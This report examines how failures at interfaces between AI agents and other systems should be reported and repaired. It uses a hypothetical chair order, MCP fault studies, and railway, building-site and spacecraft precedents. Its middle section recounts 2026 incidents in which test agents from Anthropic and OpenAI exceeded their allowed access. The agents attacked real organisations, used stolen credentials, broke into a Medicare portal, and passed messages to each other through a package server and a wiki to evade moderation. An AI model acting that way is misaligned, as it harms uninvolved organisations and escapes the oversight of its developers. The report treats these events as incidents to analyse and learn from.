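The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications use outside tools, which are offered by programs called MCP servers. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, examined 407 issues with these servers. About 60% of the faults concerned how a server worked with its tools or with the application that called it. MCP faults drew slightly more comments per participant than other bugs in the same projects, but they did not involve significantly more people, and the time to a fix hardly differed. The extra discussion is probably because maintainers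 often can't see or reproduce a user's setup and have to keep asking for logs and settings.

Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, analysed 833 faults and also found that they often arise where a server has to meet the protocol's requirements. The 55 developers they surveyed had encountered an average of 20 of the 27 kinds of fault. Both studies count only faults in the server's own code or operation, so they can't show how often it would have been better to make the repair in the application on the other side.

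### When an agent's behaviour varies between runs

The reasons for the requesting side to make the repair also apply to the buyer of the chairs. A connector could handle stable differences between the two agents, as it does in cloud software.

However, a connector depends on the other side behaving consistently. HDFS's convention for compressed files is fixed, so Spark's developers needed to learn it only once. The seller's agent might read "deadline" as the dispatch date on nine orders out of ten and as the arrival date on the tenth. If a connector subtracted four days from every date, nine deliveries would arrive on time and the tenth would arrive four days early. The buyer can't fix this by adjusting the date, so either the seller has to make its agent consistent, or someone with authority over the form has to replace the field with one that the agent reads reliably.

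Failures between agents may also be harder to notice. Of the 120 failures between cloud systems, 89 led to a crash or similar behaviour, which a tester would notice immediately. The largest group of the 255 agent bugs was silent errors (108 cases), in which the agent appeared to work normally but produced a wrong result. Likewise, a test of the two chair agents would show only an accepted order unless the tester had specified when the goods should arrive.

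Variation also increases the number of tests needed. A single run can show that Spark and Hive treat a value differently, but if the seller's agent misreads one order in 20, ten test orders will all succeed about 60% of the time. After a repair, the companies would need 59 test orders without an error to conclude with 95% confidence that misreadings affect fewer than one order in 20. This assumes the orders are independent and representative, and the result may not hold after either company changes its model.

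Chen and colleagues propose saving the model response that triggered a bug and replaying it, so that developers can test a harness repair without waiting for the model to repeat the mistake. The buyer could use this method to check that its harness queries an ambiguous acceptance from the seller before confirming the order. The buyer would still need fresh runs of the seller's agent to find out how often such acceptances occur.

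## Incidents between companies in 2026 and duties to report and investigate

Open-source projects publish their bug reports, so developers on either side of an interface can usually find out about a fault. Companies keep their agents' records private, so a company on the other side learns of a fault only if it notices the damage or somebody tells it. In 2026 several AI companies had to admit that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The published accounts show who noticed the break-ins, who told whom, and who made changes afterwards.

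In these incidents, agents working on tests or research tasks for their own developers entered the systems of organisations that had never agreed to deal with them. The incidents were therefore not failures between cooperating agents, and they don't show how often two companies' agents misread each other. They do involve a problem that starts at one company and affects another, with the records split between them, as they would be after the late delivery of the chairs. Most of the detail comes from the AI companies themselves, which had reasons to present it favourably.

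### A misunderstanding about internet access

Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can attack computers by giving them exercises against fictional companies. An outside firm, Irregular, provided the environment for some of these exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed led to attacks on the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet.

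That mismatch resembles the late delivery more than the attacks do. Anthropic attributes it to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, neither of which knew the connection was open. Anthropic wrote instructions for a sealed environment and Irregular supplied an open one, much as the buyer and the seller attached different meanings to "deadline". Anthropic concedes that both companies could have caught this by checking the connections beforehand or reviewing the logs more thoroughly. It doesn't say what the two had agreed about the network, so Irregular's environment may have departed from a specification, or there may not have been one.

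Meta had a similar incident but described it differently. According to The Indian Express, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that accidentally let a Meta model reach the internet during a test. Irregular did not immediately reply to the newspaper. The two descriptions could both be right, since each company was talking about its own tests, but they lead to different repairs. If Irregular set up a machine wrongly, it can correct the setup, but a misunderstanding gives neither company an obvious task.

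Anthropic took on the fixes itself, approaching them "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a practice of reviewing failures without assigning blame. It plans to monitor test transcripts more continuously, improve its tools for investigating them, and check its vendors more rigorously. So a company can accept a duty to repair without settling who was at fault, at least with a partner it wants to keep. But these measures were still plans when Anthropic published them, and they mostly protect Anthropic. Irregular's other customers would benefit only if Irregular, which was conducting its own investigation, changed its environments or warned them.

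No one noticed the attacks for months; the earliest dated from April. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced a breach of its own, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. It had found all three incidents by the 24th, and told Irregular and the affected organisations on the 27th. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

The quickest response came from PyPI, a public registry of Python software, whose security systems automatically removed a harmful package about an hour after a model uploaded it. By then, 15 real systems had run the package, including one belonging to a company whose credentials the model went on to use. A platform operator can evidently stop some kinds of damage long before anyone has diagnosed the problem.

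### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected the intrusion without help. OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity, and begun to reconstruct it, when the two companies' teams connected. Hugging Face announced the incident on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a worried customer that wanted to know whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

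OpenAI's technical report explains how the companies made the connection. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate one of its own tests. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

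Comparing records worked here because a credential is a unique string of characters, so two investigations that find the same one are almost certainly about the same incident. The buyer and the seller of the chairs could match their records just as easily by order number, but doing so would only confirm that both records gave the date as 14 May.

OpenAI also missed earlier chances to act. Its agents were supposed to work separately, but they had begun leaving messages for one another on Artifactory, a software package server that JFrog developed and OpenAI hosted. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team saw some of this in late May, along with internet access that the agents should not have had. On 27 June, responders traced another alert to a test that was using Artifactory this way, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need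 to be stopped.

By 4 July the agents' activity had brought the server down. OpenAI's responders blocked the route the agents had found, removed a shared credential, and reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July. The tests resumed on the 7th, and on the 8th the agents reached the internet through a different flaw. The people leading the repair had not known about the message board or understood its significance. They repaired the immediate weakness, as Spark's developers did when they changed the minimum file size. One company ran both the agents and the server, yet what one team knew did not reach the people who needed it. Two companies would have to share such information without a manager in charge of both.

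Each company eventually changed what it controlled. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and replaced credentials, while OpenAI shut down the tests and removed Artifactory from the research environment where they ran. OpenAI and JFrog also reproduced the flaws and checked the patches together, the closest these incidents came to a joint repair. It helped that the flaws in JFrog's product could be demonstrated, because JFrog could hardly reply that the software was working as intended. A project can give that reply when the fault lies in a mismatch between systems.

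Hugging Face and OpenAI also shared part of the investigation. Each examined its own systems, and OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem. OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked them to examine only events between 7 and 13 July. In September, Fortune (2026) added that OpenAI had set the terms of the review, which left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

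The outside researchers' review was substantial, at 91 pages, but the week it covered began just after the first repair. That period excludes the warnings of late May and June, which best explain why the repair fell short. If the chair seller commissioned a review that began on the day its agent received the order, that review could likewise be accurate and still miss the seller's decision about what "deadline" should mean.

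### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files behind a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and the Australian government did not notice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
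|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it |

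OpenAI notified Services Australia 12 weeks after the intrusion and at least 29 days after learning of it. It sent the notice to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, which the agency's staff checked once a day. Staff then took four days, including a weekend, to confirm the vulnerability. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he said investigators would also examine why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach.

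OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email.

OpenAI and the Australian government each had facts the other needed to understand the intrusion. Only Services Australia could check its server logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI described, and the government needed OpenAI to explain what the agent had been trying to do. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the intrusion to July, while the tabled documents date it to June. It reports that officials were not confident they understood the intrusion until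 OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. By investigating alone first, OpenAI delayed the conversation that would have given both sides the missing facts. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, even with partial information.

The buyer of the chairs would face the same choice on 18 May. It could study its own agent's logs for a month and find nothing wrong, or ask the seller on the first day how the seller's agent had interpreted the date.

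Both sides had something to repair after the Medicare breach. Services Australia closed the portal, moved the data to more secure systems, and set up a team to deal with the coding vulnerabilities. OpenAI promised additional monitoring while it trains new models. Both repairs are needed, because securing the portal doesn't stop the agents from entering other websites, and other intruders could still exploit the portal if only the agents were changed. The repairs can't conflict, so nobody had to coordinate them. By contrast, when the buyer and the seller both change how they treat a delivery date, they can undo each other's work. Prompt notice would prevent that only if it included the change the sender intended to make.

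### What reporting rules would require

Most of the notices in these incidents were voluntary or followed no fixed timetable. European law has some of the more detailed duties to report failures in software and AI. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents with high-risk AI systems, and a separate code of practice covers the companies that provide general-purpose models. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of products with digital elements, which include most software sold as a product. In the security industry, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes guidelines for flaws that affect several vendors.

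| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | At most 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority in the country concerned | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
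| EU code for general-purpose AI | A serious cybersecurity breach, or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 5 days for the breach, 15 for the harm | AI Office and national authorities | Voluntary code |
| Cyber Resilience Act, exploited vulnerabilities | A malicious actor exploits a vulnerability in a manufacturer's product | Warning in 24 hours, notice in 72, final report 14 days after a remedy exists | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency; users also need to know | In force since 11 September 2026 |
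| Cyber Resilience Act, components | A manufacturer finds a vulnerability in a component of its product | None fixed | Whoever makes or maintains the component | Starts on 11 December 2027 |
| FIRST's multi-party guidelines | A vulnerability affects several vendors | The parties agree on one | The other vendors, often through a coordinator | Voluntary |

Article 73 does not cover the late chairs, because ordering furniture is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses and four days of lost sales is not serious harm. Suppose instead that a hospital's agent orders oxygen from a supplier's agent, the two attach different meanings to "deadline", and a patient dies. The death meets the condition about harm, but there is no duty to report it under the article unless at least one of the agents counts as a high-risk system.

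If both do, each agent's provider has to report on its own system, investigate it and take corrective action. While investigating, a provider must tell the authority before altering its system in a way that could obscure the cause. This preserves evidence but may delay repairs. A deployer that identifies a serious incident has to inform its provider, so information passes up each company's own supply chain. But Article 73 doesn't oblige the two providers to compare their specifications. Each could truthfully report that its agent had interpreted the date as designed. An authority might notice the mismatch if it received both reports.

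The code for general-purpose models has a similar limit. OpenAI's agents left posts on a dormant German wiki, whose moderators had been deleting the pages since June, and one agent posted a way for the others to get around the deletions. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* concludes that this episode fits none of the code's categories cleanly. The late delivery doesn't either, because nobody broke into anything and no one suffered serious harm.

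OpenAI has since adopted voluntary rules that cover some less serious cases, published on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. It set no timetable for complex cases, which may involve notifying third parties. Kwon's later promise of immediate notice would supply the missing deadline if OpenAI keeps it. The framework would still not cover the late delivery, because it applies to models that depart from their intended goals or instructions, and both chair agents followed theirs.

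The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report exploited vulnerabilities deals with attacks, so an honest misreading of a date would not trigger it. The flaws in JFrog's Artifactory come closer to triggering it, but OpenAI's agents exploited them in July, before the duty took effect. If they had done so in October, JFrog would have had to decide whether an agent trying to pass a test counts as a "malicious actor", the term used in the Act's definition of an exploited vulnerability. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaws, but this duty would not have required it to, because OpenAI was a user of the product and not its manufacturer.

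The Act's rule on components comes closer to a repair duty. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component has to tell whoever maintains it and fix the problem in its own product. If the manufacturer has written a modification, it has to share that too. An integrator therefore can't patch its own side without telling the maintainer, as can happen with connectors between cloud systems. But the rule only covers a product and its components. The buyer's agent and the seller's agent are separate products that meet in a marketplace, and neither is a component of the other. An undefined date also isn't obviously a vulnerability unless someone can use it for an attack.

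FIRST's guidelines come closest to what the buyer and the seller need, because they cover cases in which several vendors have to act. They encourage vendors to find out who else is affected, agree on a timetable, prepare their repairs and publish together. If the two chair companies had worked this way, they would have noticed that both were about to correct the same four days. The guidelines are voluntary, however, and the pressure to follow them comes largely from the prospect of publicity. The CERT Coordination Center, an American body that often mediates between vendors, normally publishes a vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. The prospect of publicity puts less pressure on companies when the flaw causes late furniture deliveries.

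Each mandatory trigger applies to a single incident or security flaw. An interface fault can therefore recur hundreds of times, costing each trader very little, without any single case reaching an authority. Only someone who receives complaints from many traders, such as the marketplace operator, is likely to see that the complaints all concern the same field.

### A response plan agreed before anything goes wrong

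Reid and colleagues expect controls on agents to depend increasingly on shared frameworks as more organisations become involved. They advise agreeing in advance on how to handle failures where no single agent is to blame. This makes sense because once a delivery of chairs is late, the buyer and the seller each know which explanation would cost them less. Before that, either could lose a future dispute, so a fair procedure is easier for both to accept.

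A marketplace is well suited to such a plan because its operator can require companies to accept it before trading. Two companies whose agents meet on the open internet have no prior agreement that could include it. They could each adopt a standard procedure separately, but each would have to trust that the other had done so.

The incidents suggest that the marketplace's plan should require each trader to name a contact who reads reports promptly, so that notices don't sit in a general inbox. Traders would keep a common order number and a record of how their agents interpreted each important field. A trader that suspected a mismatch would send a first notice within, say, two days, even if it could not yet explain the failure. Neither side would change how its agent treats the affected field until both had told the operator what they planned.

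The plan also has to deal with small losses. OpenAI has been spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to search its records for past incidents, and a furniture seller can't afford anything similar to investigate a few late chair deliveries. The operator could instead count complaints by field and open an investigation after the tenth one about "deadline". Ten is an arbitrary threshold, but it would direct attention to recurring faults, which are the ones worth repairing.

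Even a prompt, accurate joint investigation could leave the field undefined, because the buyer and the seller can't edit the marketplace's order form. Services Australia, by contrast, could take its own portal offline without anyone's consent once it had confirmed the problem. Unless the plan commits the marketplace operator to decide on a change by a certain date, the two companies may agree completely about the cause and still have to work around it.

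Companies will have reasons to resist even a modest plan, including confidentiality. The instructions to the seller's agent might include the lowest price it may accept, which the seller is unlikely to show a buyer. But the investigation needs only the part about delivery dates. If more is needed, an outsider can review the records in confidence. To protect the organisations its models had attacked, Anthropic declined to release most of its transcripts, but it was discussing a review that would give METR access to all of them. The marketplace operator could review the records in the chairs case, but its own form is one of the possible causes of the problem.

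Confidentiality can also keep information about an incident from others who need it. On 18 September the head of information security at Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. A government agency has good reasons to want some control over such an announcement. But if the buyer and the seller made the same agreement, other traders would keep using the "deadline" field without knowing that sellers interpret it in two ways. The operator could warn them without naming the companies or giving details of the order.

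Legal privilege is harder to work around. OpenAI's outside lawyers took part in the response to the Hugging Face breach, and the experts retained to assist them included the security firm CrowdStrike. In the United States, a company that arranges an investigation this way can sometimes withhold the experts' analysis from an opponent in court, but it may lose that protection if it shares the analysis. Lawyers therefore have reason to advise against a joint written report. OpenAI still compared evidence with Hugging Face and published its own 37-page account. Privilege mainly protects advice and analysis, and repairing the order form depends on simpler facts, namely the date in the order and the two ways the agents used it.

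A written account of the cause may also look like an admission, so a company that expects a lawsuit will be careful about what it signs. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Anthropic told organisations about attacks they had not noticed and published an unflattering account three days later. But it was under public scrutiny after OpenAI's announcement, and its account left open how much of the fault lay with Irregular. A furniture seller with one dissatisfied customer faces no such scrutiny and may prefer to say nothing. The plan could reduce the risk by stating that a notice is not an admission of fault, and by asking both companies to sign only a record of what each agent received, how it interpreted the field and what it did. Such a clause would bind the traders who accepted it, but not the buyer's own customers, who might also have been waiting for the chairs.

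## How railways, building sites and spacecraft projects assign interfaces

A response plan leads to a repair only if it assigns somebody to change the order form. Railways, building sites and spacecraft projects had to assign such jobs long before there were AI agents, and they have settled on different ways of doing it. In all three, separate organisations make things that have to fit together, and a bad fit can kill people or destroy a very expensive machine.

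| | Who has to act | What triggers the duty | If the parties disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways (EU) | The company that wants to make a change, together with the companies it affects | A change that affects safety | The company that wants the change has to find a solution |
| Building sites (US) | Every employer that causes a hazard, has workers near it, has the job of fixing it or controls the site | A hazard that breaks a safety standard | Each employer still has to do what its own authority allows |
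| Spacecraft | Each team builds to a shared specification | Work on either side of the interface, or a change to the specification | The lead organisation decides |

### Whoever changes the railway coordinates

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* sets out how companies assess the risks of changing a railway. It calls the company behind a change the proposer. If a train operator wants to run a heavier train on another company's track, the operator is the proposer and has to coordinate how the companies manage the risks they share where the wheel meets the rail.

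The proposer first judges whether the change is significant for safety. It considers the worst credible failure, how new and complex the change is, how hard it would be to monitor or reverse, and how it adds to other recent changes that seemed minor by themselves. If the change is not significant, the proposer only has to record why. If it is significant, the proposer works with the other companies to identify hazards and keeps a record that names who controls each one. An independent assessor checks the work, though the proposer may reject the assessor's conclusions if it documents its reasons.

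A company that cannot control a hazard may transfer it to another company, but only if that company agrees. The hazard counts as controlled only once the recipient has evaluated the risk and everyone concerned has accepted the solution. This prevents one project from reporting a problem to another, considering the matter closed, and never hearing that the other sees no problem, which happens easily in software. The proposer also may not give a company a task outside that company's responsibility and control.

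If the companies can't agree, the proposer has to find a solution. It can't make the track owner accept a hazard, but it must declare in writing that all identified hazards are under control. If the track owner refuses to strengthen the rails, for example, a train operator proposing a change may have to redesign its train or give up the change. The regulation leaves civil liability to national law, so a company can be responsible for managing a hazard without having agreed to pay for an accident.

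This method would have prevented the chairs from arriving four days early. The buyer wanted its agent to enter the dispatch date as the deadline, which would have made the buyer the proposer. A proposer is responsible for how its change fits into the whole system, so the buyer would have had to consult the seller, who was planning a change of its own, and consider the other sellers on the marketplace.

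The method would have done less about the original late delivery, because its duties start only when something changes. The only obvious change was the buyer's decision to let an agent place orders that a person used to place. The buyer itself would have judged whether that change was significant, and could reasonably have concluded that it wasn't, because the agent was filling in the usual form.

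Railway rules also require anyone who discovers that a safety measure is inadequate to tell the proposer, who tells the company that operates the measure. That company must then warn everyone affected, including any users it knows of who rely on the same measure in other systems. Two railway companies would break this rule if they settled a problem like the "deadline" field in private and left others to run into it.

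The regulation describes a procedure but gives no evidence of how well it works. It required the EU's railway agency to report on that by May 2018. Britain's experience before these rules existed gives some idea of what a railway is like when nobody coordinates the interface.

### The wheel and the rail after Hatfield

On 17 October 2000 an express train derailed at 185 km/h near Hatfield, north of London, killing four people and injuring more than 70. A rail had shattered because of rolling contact fatigue, in which cracks grow as wheels repeatedly load the rail. According to the Health and Safety Commission's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* (2002), the rail was already known to be in poor condition, and it should have been replaced or trains should have slowed down. The official inquiry blamed Balfour Beatty, which maintained the track, and Railtrack, which owned it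 and supervised the maintenance.

Kemp, in *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash*, accepts that the maintenance was bad but asks why ordinary trains were cracking the rails. He attributes the cracking to a series of separate decisions, most of them sensible, whose combined effect on rail fatigue nobody considered. Smaller wheels allowed lower floors, which helped wheelchair users, but they concentrated the load on a smaller patch of rail. Stiffer suspension suited higher speeds but pushed harder on the rail in curves.

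Railways grease wheel flanges to reduce wear in curves, using lubricators on the train or beside the track. When the government privatised the railway in the 1990s, it became unclear whether the train operator or the track owner had to keep the flanges greased. After the accident, it emerged that many of the lubricators were not working. ORR, Britain's rail regulator, lists lubrication among the protections against wheels climbing off the rail that are "not formally managed", but that list does not cover cracks in the rail.

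Kemp mainly complains that after privatisation no person or organisation was accountable for the safety of the railway as a whole, and that the companies had no forum for discussing the interface. He was engineering director of the business that built the locomotive, so he has some reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't focus on individual companies. But he also says that British Rail, which had owned both the trains and the track, never managed this interface particularly well and never included rolling contact fatigue in a train specification. So a common owner can still overlook an interface that it has the authority to repair.

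The industry set up the Wheel-Rail Interface System Authority (WRISA) in May 2001. It brought the companies together, and Ingenia's *Why Rails Crack?* describes the laboratory and field tests it ran to work out how to design and maintain suspension, rail and track. According to Rail Engineer, an early view was that the trains were causing all the cracking. The Hatfield investigators named a lead for each of their recommendations. They assigned track inspection to Railtrack alone, and assigned research into the cracking and a review of train and track design to Railtrack and the train operators together.

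WRISA's members soon voted to wind it up, according to Railway Gazette, because they could not get affordable insurance against personal liability while people and companies were awaiting trial over Hatfield. Fear of liability got in the way of repair. A trader's staff might be just as reluctant to sit on a committee about the "deadline" field if a court could later hold them responsible for its decisions.

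WRISA's research also hadn't led to many decisions. At a conference shortly before the vote, the wheel-rail specialist Stuart Grassie complained that "there doesn't seem to be anyone who can make a decision about anything", however much evidence there was. He gave the example of a hardened type of rail that other countries used widely but Britain would no longer install, because the rail at Hatfield had been that type.

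The courts dealt with punishment separately from the question of who should look after the wheel and the rail. A judge dismissed the manslaughter charges against the executives, but Balfour Beatty and Railtrack's successor, Network Rail, were convicted of breaking health and safety law. Building magazine reported that Balfour Beatty's fine later fell from £10 million to £7.5 million.

A committee sponsored by RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, took over WRISA's work in 2004, and Rail Engineer's *Vehicle-Track Interface* (2022) describes it as still leading work on the interface. Joint work can be slow, however. After a train derailed on debris at Carmont in Scotland in August 2020, accident investigators made a recommendation that led to research on guiding derailed trains. Rail Engineer's *Adhere & V/TSIC* covers this research in its report on one of the committee's seminars. The recommendation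 was still open in May 2025, according to *RAIB Report* (Stewart, 2025), a letter from the regulator to the investigators.

Broken rails in Britain fell from 952 in 2000 to 68 in 2021/22. Hazell credits better management of the rails, and Kemp says Network Rail replaced and ground far more rail than its predecessors, with a 200% increase in subsidy. Much of the repair therefore came from one side of the interface, as it usually does in cloud software. The committee's research may have helped Network Rail decide what to do, but the totals can't separate the effect of the research from that of the extra work. The industry's risk model would not easily have shown an effect on interface failures either, because, as RSSB (2015) acknowledged, it gave each event a single primary cause and did not routinely consider combinations.

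### Four roles on a building site

On an American building site, one contractor's workers may fall through a hole that another contractor left open. OSHA's *Multi-Employer Citation Policy* (1999) sets out which employers the agency's safety inspectors should cite for such a violation. Inspectors work out which of four roles each employer has, then check whether it did what the role requires. One employer can have several roles, and inspectors can cite several employers for one hazard.

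| Role | Definition | In the late delivery | What the role would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating | Caused the hazard | The marketplace operator, which left "deadline" undefined; arguably also the buyer and seller, who each assumed a meaning | Not to cause the problem, or else to limit the harm and tell whoever can fix it |
| Exposing | Has workers exposed to the hazard | The buyer, which lost the sales | Ask for a correction, warn its own staff, and confirm arrival dates some other way in the meantime |
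| Correcting | Has the job of fixing the hazard | Whoever maintains the order form, perhaps a software contractor | Check the form and fix problems promptly |
| Controlling | Supervises the site and can correct hazards or make others do so | The marketplace operator, if it supervises trading | Take reasonable care to find problems and get them corrected |

An employer without the authority to fix a hazard still has a duty to act. In one of OSHA's examples, a contractor damages a guardrail that it has no authority to repair. It avoids a citation by keeping everyone away from the edge and telling the controlling employer. In another, a cleaning contractor asks a plant's operator to put guardrails around a hole, and the operator refuses. OSHA would still cite the contractor, because the contractor could have given its workers personal fall protection. Under this approach, the buyer and the seller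 could not each wait for the other to act.

The controlling employer has to do more than point out problems. OSHA would cite a general contractor that told its painters about missing fall protection at every inspection but did nothing more. OSHA would not expect the contractor to know the painters' trade as well as they do, or to inspect as often as they should. A marketplace operator in this position would not have to understand every seller's agent, but it would have to do more than remind a seller about delivery dates ten times.

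A party can have control even without a contractual right to enforce the rules. OSHA describes a construction manager whose contract denies it any right to enforce safety but lets it set schedules and resolve disputes between subcontractors. OSHA counts the manager as a controlling employer because those powers inevitably affect safety. By the same reasoning, a marketplace that settles disputes and decides how traders deal with each other would have control even if its terms disclaimed responsibility for what its fields mean. An architect who writes specifications and points out hazards but can't enforce anything doesn't have control, and a protocol steward is in much the same position.

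The analogy is limited because the four roles apply only when a hazard violates a specific standard, such as one that requires guardrails. If OSHA has to rely on the law's general duty clause, it can cite only exposing employers. No standard requires a marketplace to define "deadline", so applying the policy strictly would give a duty only to the buyer, which already had a strong reason to avoid late chairs.

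Safety+Health's *Workplace exposure* says that an earlier, informal version of the policy caused confusion, and that the 1999 version has stayed in place for more than two decades despite numerous court challenges. The policy contains no data on results, and its survival in court does not show that it has reduced accidents.

### A written interface that nobody checked

Teams that build different parts of a spacecraft record how the parts will fit together in an interface control document. It might give the positions of the bolt holes for a mechanical joint, or the fields, format and units for a data file. Neither team can change the document alone. Typically, a working group with engineers from both sides works out what a proposed change would affect before approving it, and the lead organisation decides if they can't agree. The marketplace doesn't even have such a document for its order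 form, though it would need only one line, defining "deadline" as the day the goods arrive.

The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 shows that a written interface specification may not be enough by itself. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission and navigated the spacecraft, while Lockheed Martin Astronautics built and operated it. The spacecraft regularly fired small thrusters to slow its flywheels, and each firing slightly altered its course. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) found that the specification required the data on these firings in newton-seconds, but the ground software delivered them in pound-seconds. The navigators assumed the data followed the specification, so they underestimated the effect of each firing by a factor of 4.45.

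Tang and colleagues cite this loss as a classic failure between two systems, but it does not fit their own definition of such a failure, and it differs from the late delivery. The orbiter's teams had a shared interface definition that the software on one side did not comply with, while the two chair agents had no shared definition at all.

Engineers fixed part of the interface during the flight. For the first four months, format errors made the files unusable, so the navigators estimated the firings from emailed notices. The format was correct by April 1999, and within a week something was clearly wrong with the data. The files still used the wrong units, which a correct format did not prevent, just as the marketplace's form will accept a wrong date if it is a valid one. The navigators tried to resolve the conflict by email instead of using the project's formal procedure for reporting anomalies,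 which would have tracked it.

Engineers also failed to tell the navigators about a change that affected the interface. They had planned to flip the spacecraft every day to cancel out the uneven push of sunlight on its single solar array, but they dropped the plan. As a result, the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. The file's fields stayed the same, so a working group that looked only at the file's specification might have missed the change too.

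The last course correction was meant to bring the orbiter within 226 km of Mars. Estimates fell to between 150 and 170 km over the next week, and to 110 km about an hour before the spacecraft began to enter orbit. It could not survive below 80 km, and later calculations put its actual altitude at 57 km. Staff discussed an emergency manoeuvre but had not prepared one. Four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and the error in the units was found two days later. They might have found it as quickly if they had consulted each other in April, although the loss probably made them look harder.

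The mishap board found that the teams had not properly used the specification when developing and testing the software, and apparently had not tested it from end to end. NASA (2009) later attributed the loss to this verification failure. In a statement SpaceNews carried soon after the loss, NASA had also blamed the checks that should have caught the error, not the error itself. For a second spacecraft then on its way to Mars, the board recommended auditing all data passed between JPL and Lockheed Martin and appointing a mission systems engineer to connect the teams. It also noticed that people on that project had become defensive since the loss, which was making communication worse.

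One lost spacecraft can't show how often interface control documents work, because mishap boards investigate only failures. But it does show that a marketplace would have to test whether sellers' agents follow its definition of "deadline". The orbiter's software made the same mistake every time, so a single end-to-end test could have exposed it, whereas an agent that misreads only some orders could pass the same test and fail later.

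### What agents lack

All three arrangements depend on the parties knowing who the others are. A train operator knows whose track it uses, a general contractor has a contract with its painters, and JPL could telephone Lockheed Martin. A marketplace can meet this condition by registering its traders. On the open internet, a buyer may not know which company runs the agent that accepted its order, so it can't ask that company to take over a hazard.

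A regulator or a lead customer such as NASA can also insist on a decision from the parties. The companies involved in Hatfield formed a joint body that still struggled to get decisions, which shows how much this authority matters. A marketplace operator has some of this power over its traders. On building sites, however, OSHA can also cite the controlling employer, while no comparable body supervises a marketplace operator that leaves its own form undefined.

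How quickly agents can change is a problem even in a well-run marketplace. Trains and track change over years, which leaves time to assess a new suspension, and even a building contractor can inspect its guardrails twice a day. A seller can replace the language model behind its agent in an afternoon, and the model's vendor may update it without the seller deciding anything. The rail method does make whoever proposes a change responsible for risks that their suppliers introduce. But to apply that rule, the seller would have to know that its vendor had updated the model, and treat the update as a change even though nobody at the seller had proposed one.

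## Economic arguments about who should repair an interface

A regulator can require a repair that no company wants to pay for alone. Most companies whose agents trade with each other have no such regulator, so each compares the cost of a repair with its own losses from the fault. Invented figures for the late delivery show how this can prevent a repair that is well worth making.

Suppose the confusion over "deadline" costs €90,000 a year. The buyer loses €30,000 in sales, the seller €30,000 in refunds and the marketplace €30,000 in fees. Any one of them could fix the problem alone. The repair would also cost money every year, because somebody has to keep the fix working as the agents change.

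| Company | Cost of repair | Effect on that company | Joint gain for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | €35,000 | €5,000 worse off | €55,000 |
| Marketplace | €40,000 | €10,000 worse off | €50,000 |
| Buyer | €50,000 | €20,000 worse off | €40,000 |

Nobody makes the repair, because each company would spend more than the €30,000 it would save. The companies miss out on a combined gain of €55,000 because the seller would lose €5,000 by making the repair.

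### Paying someone else to do it

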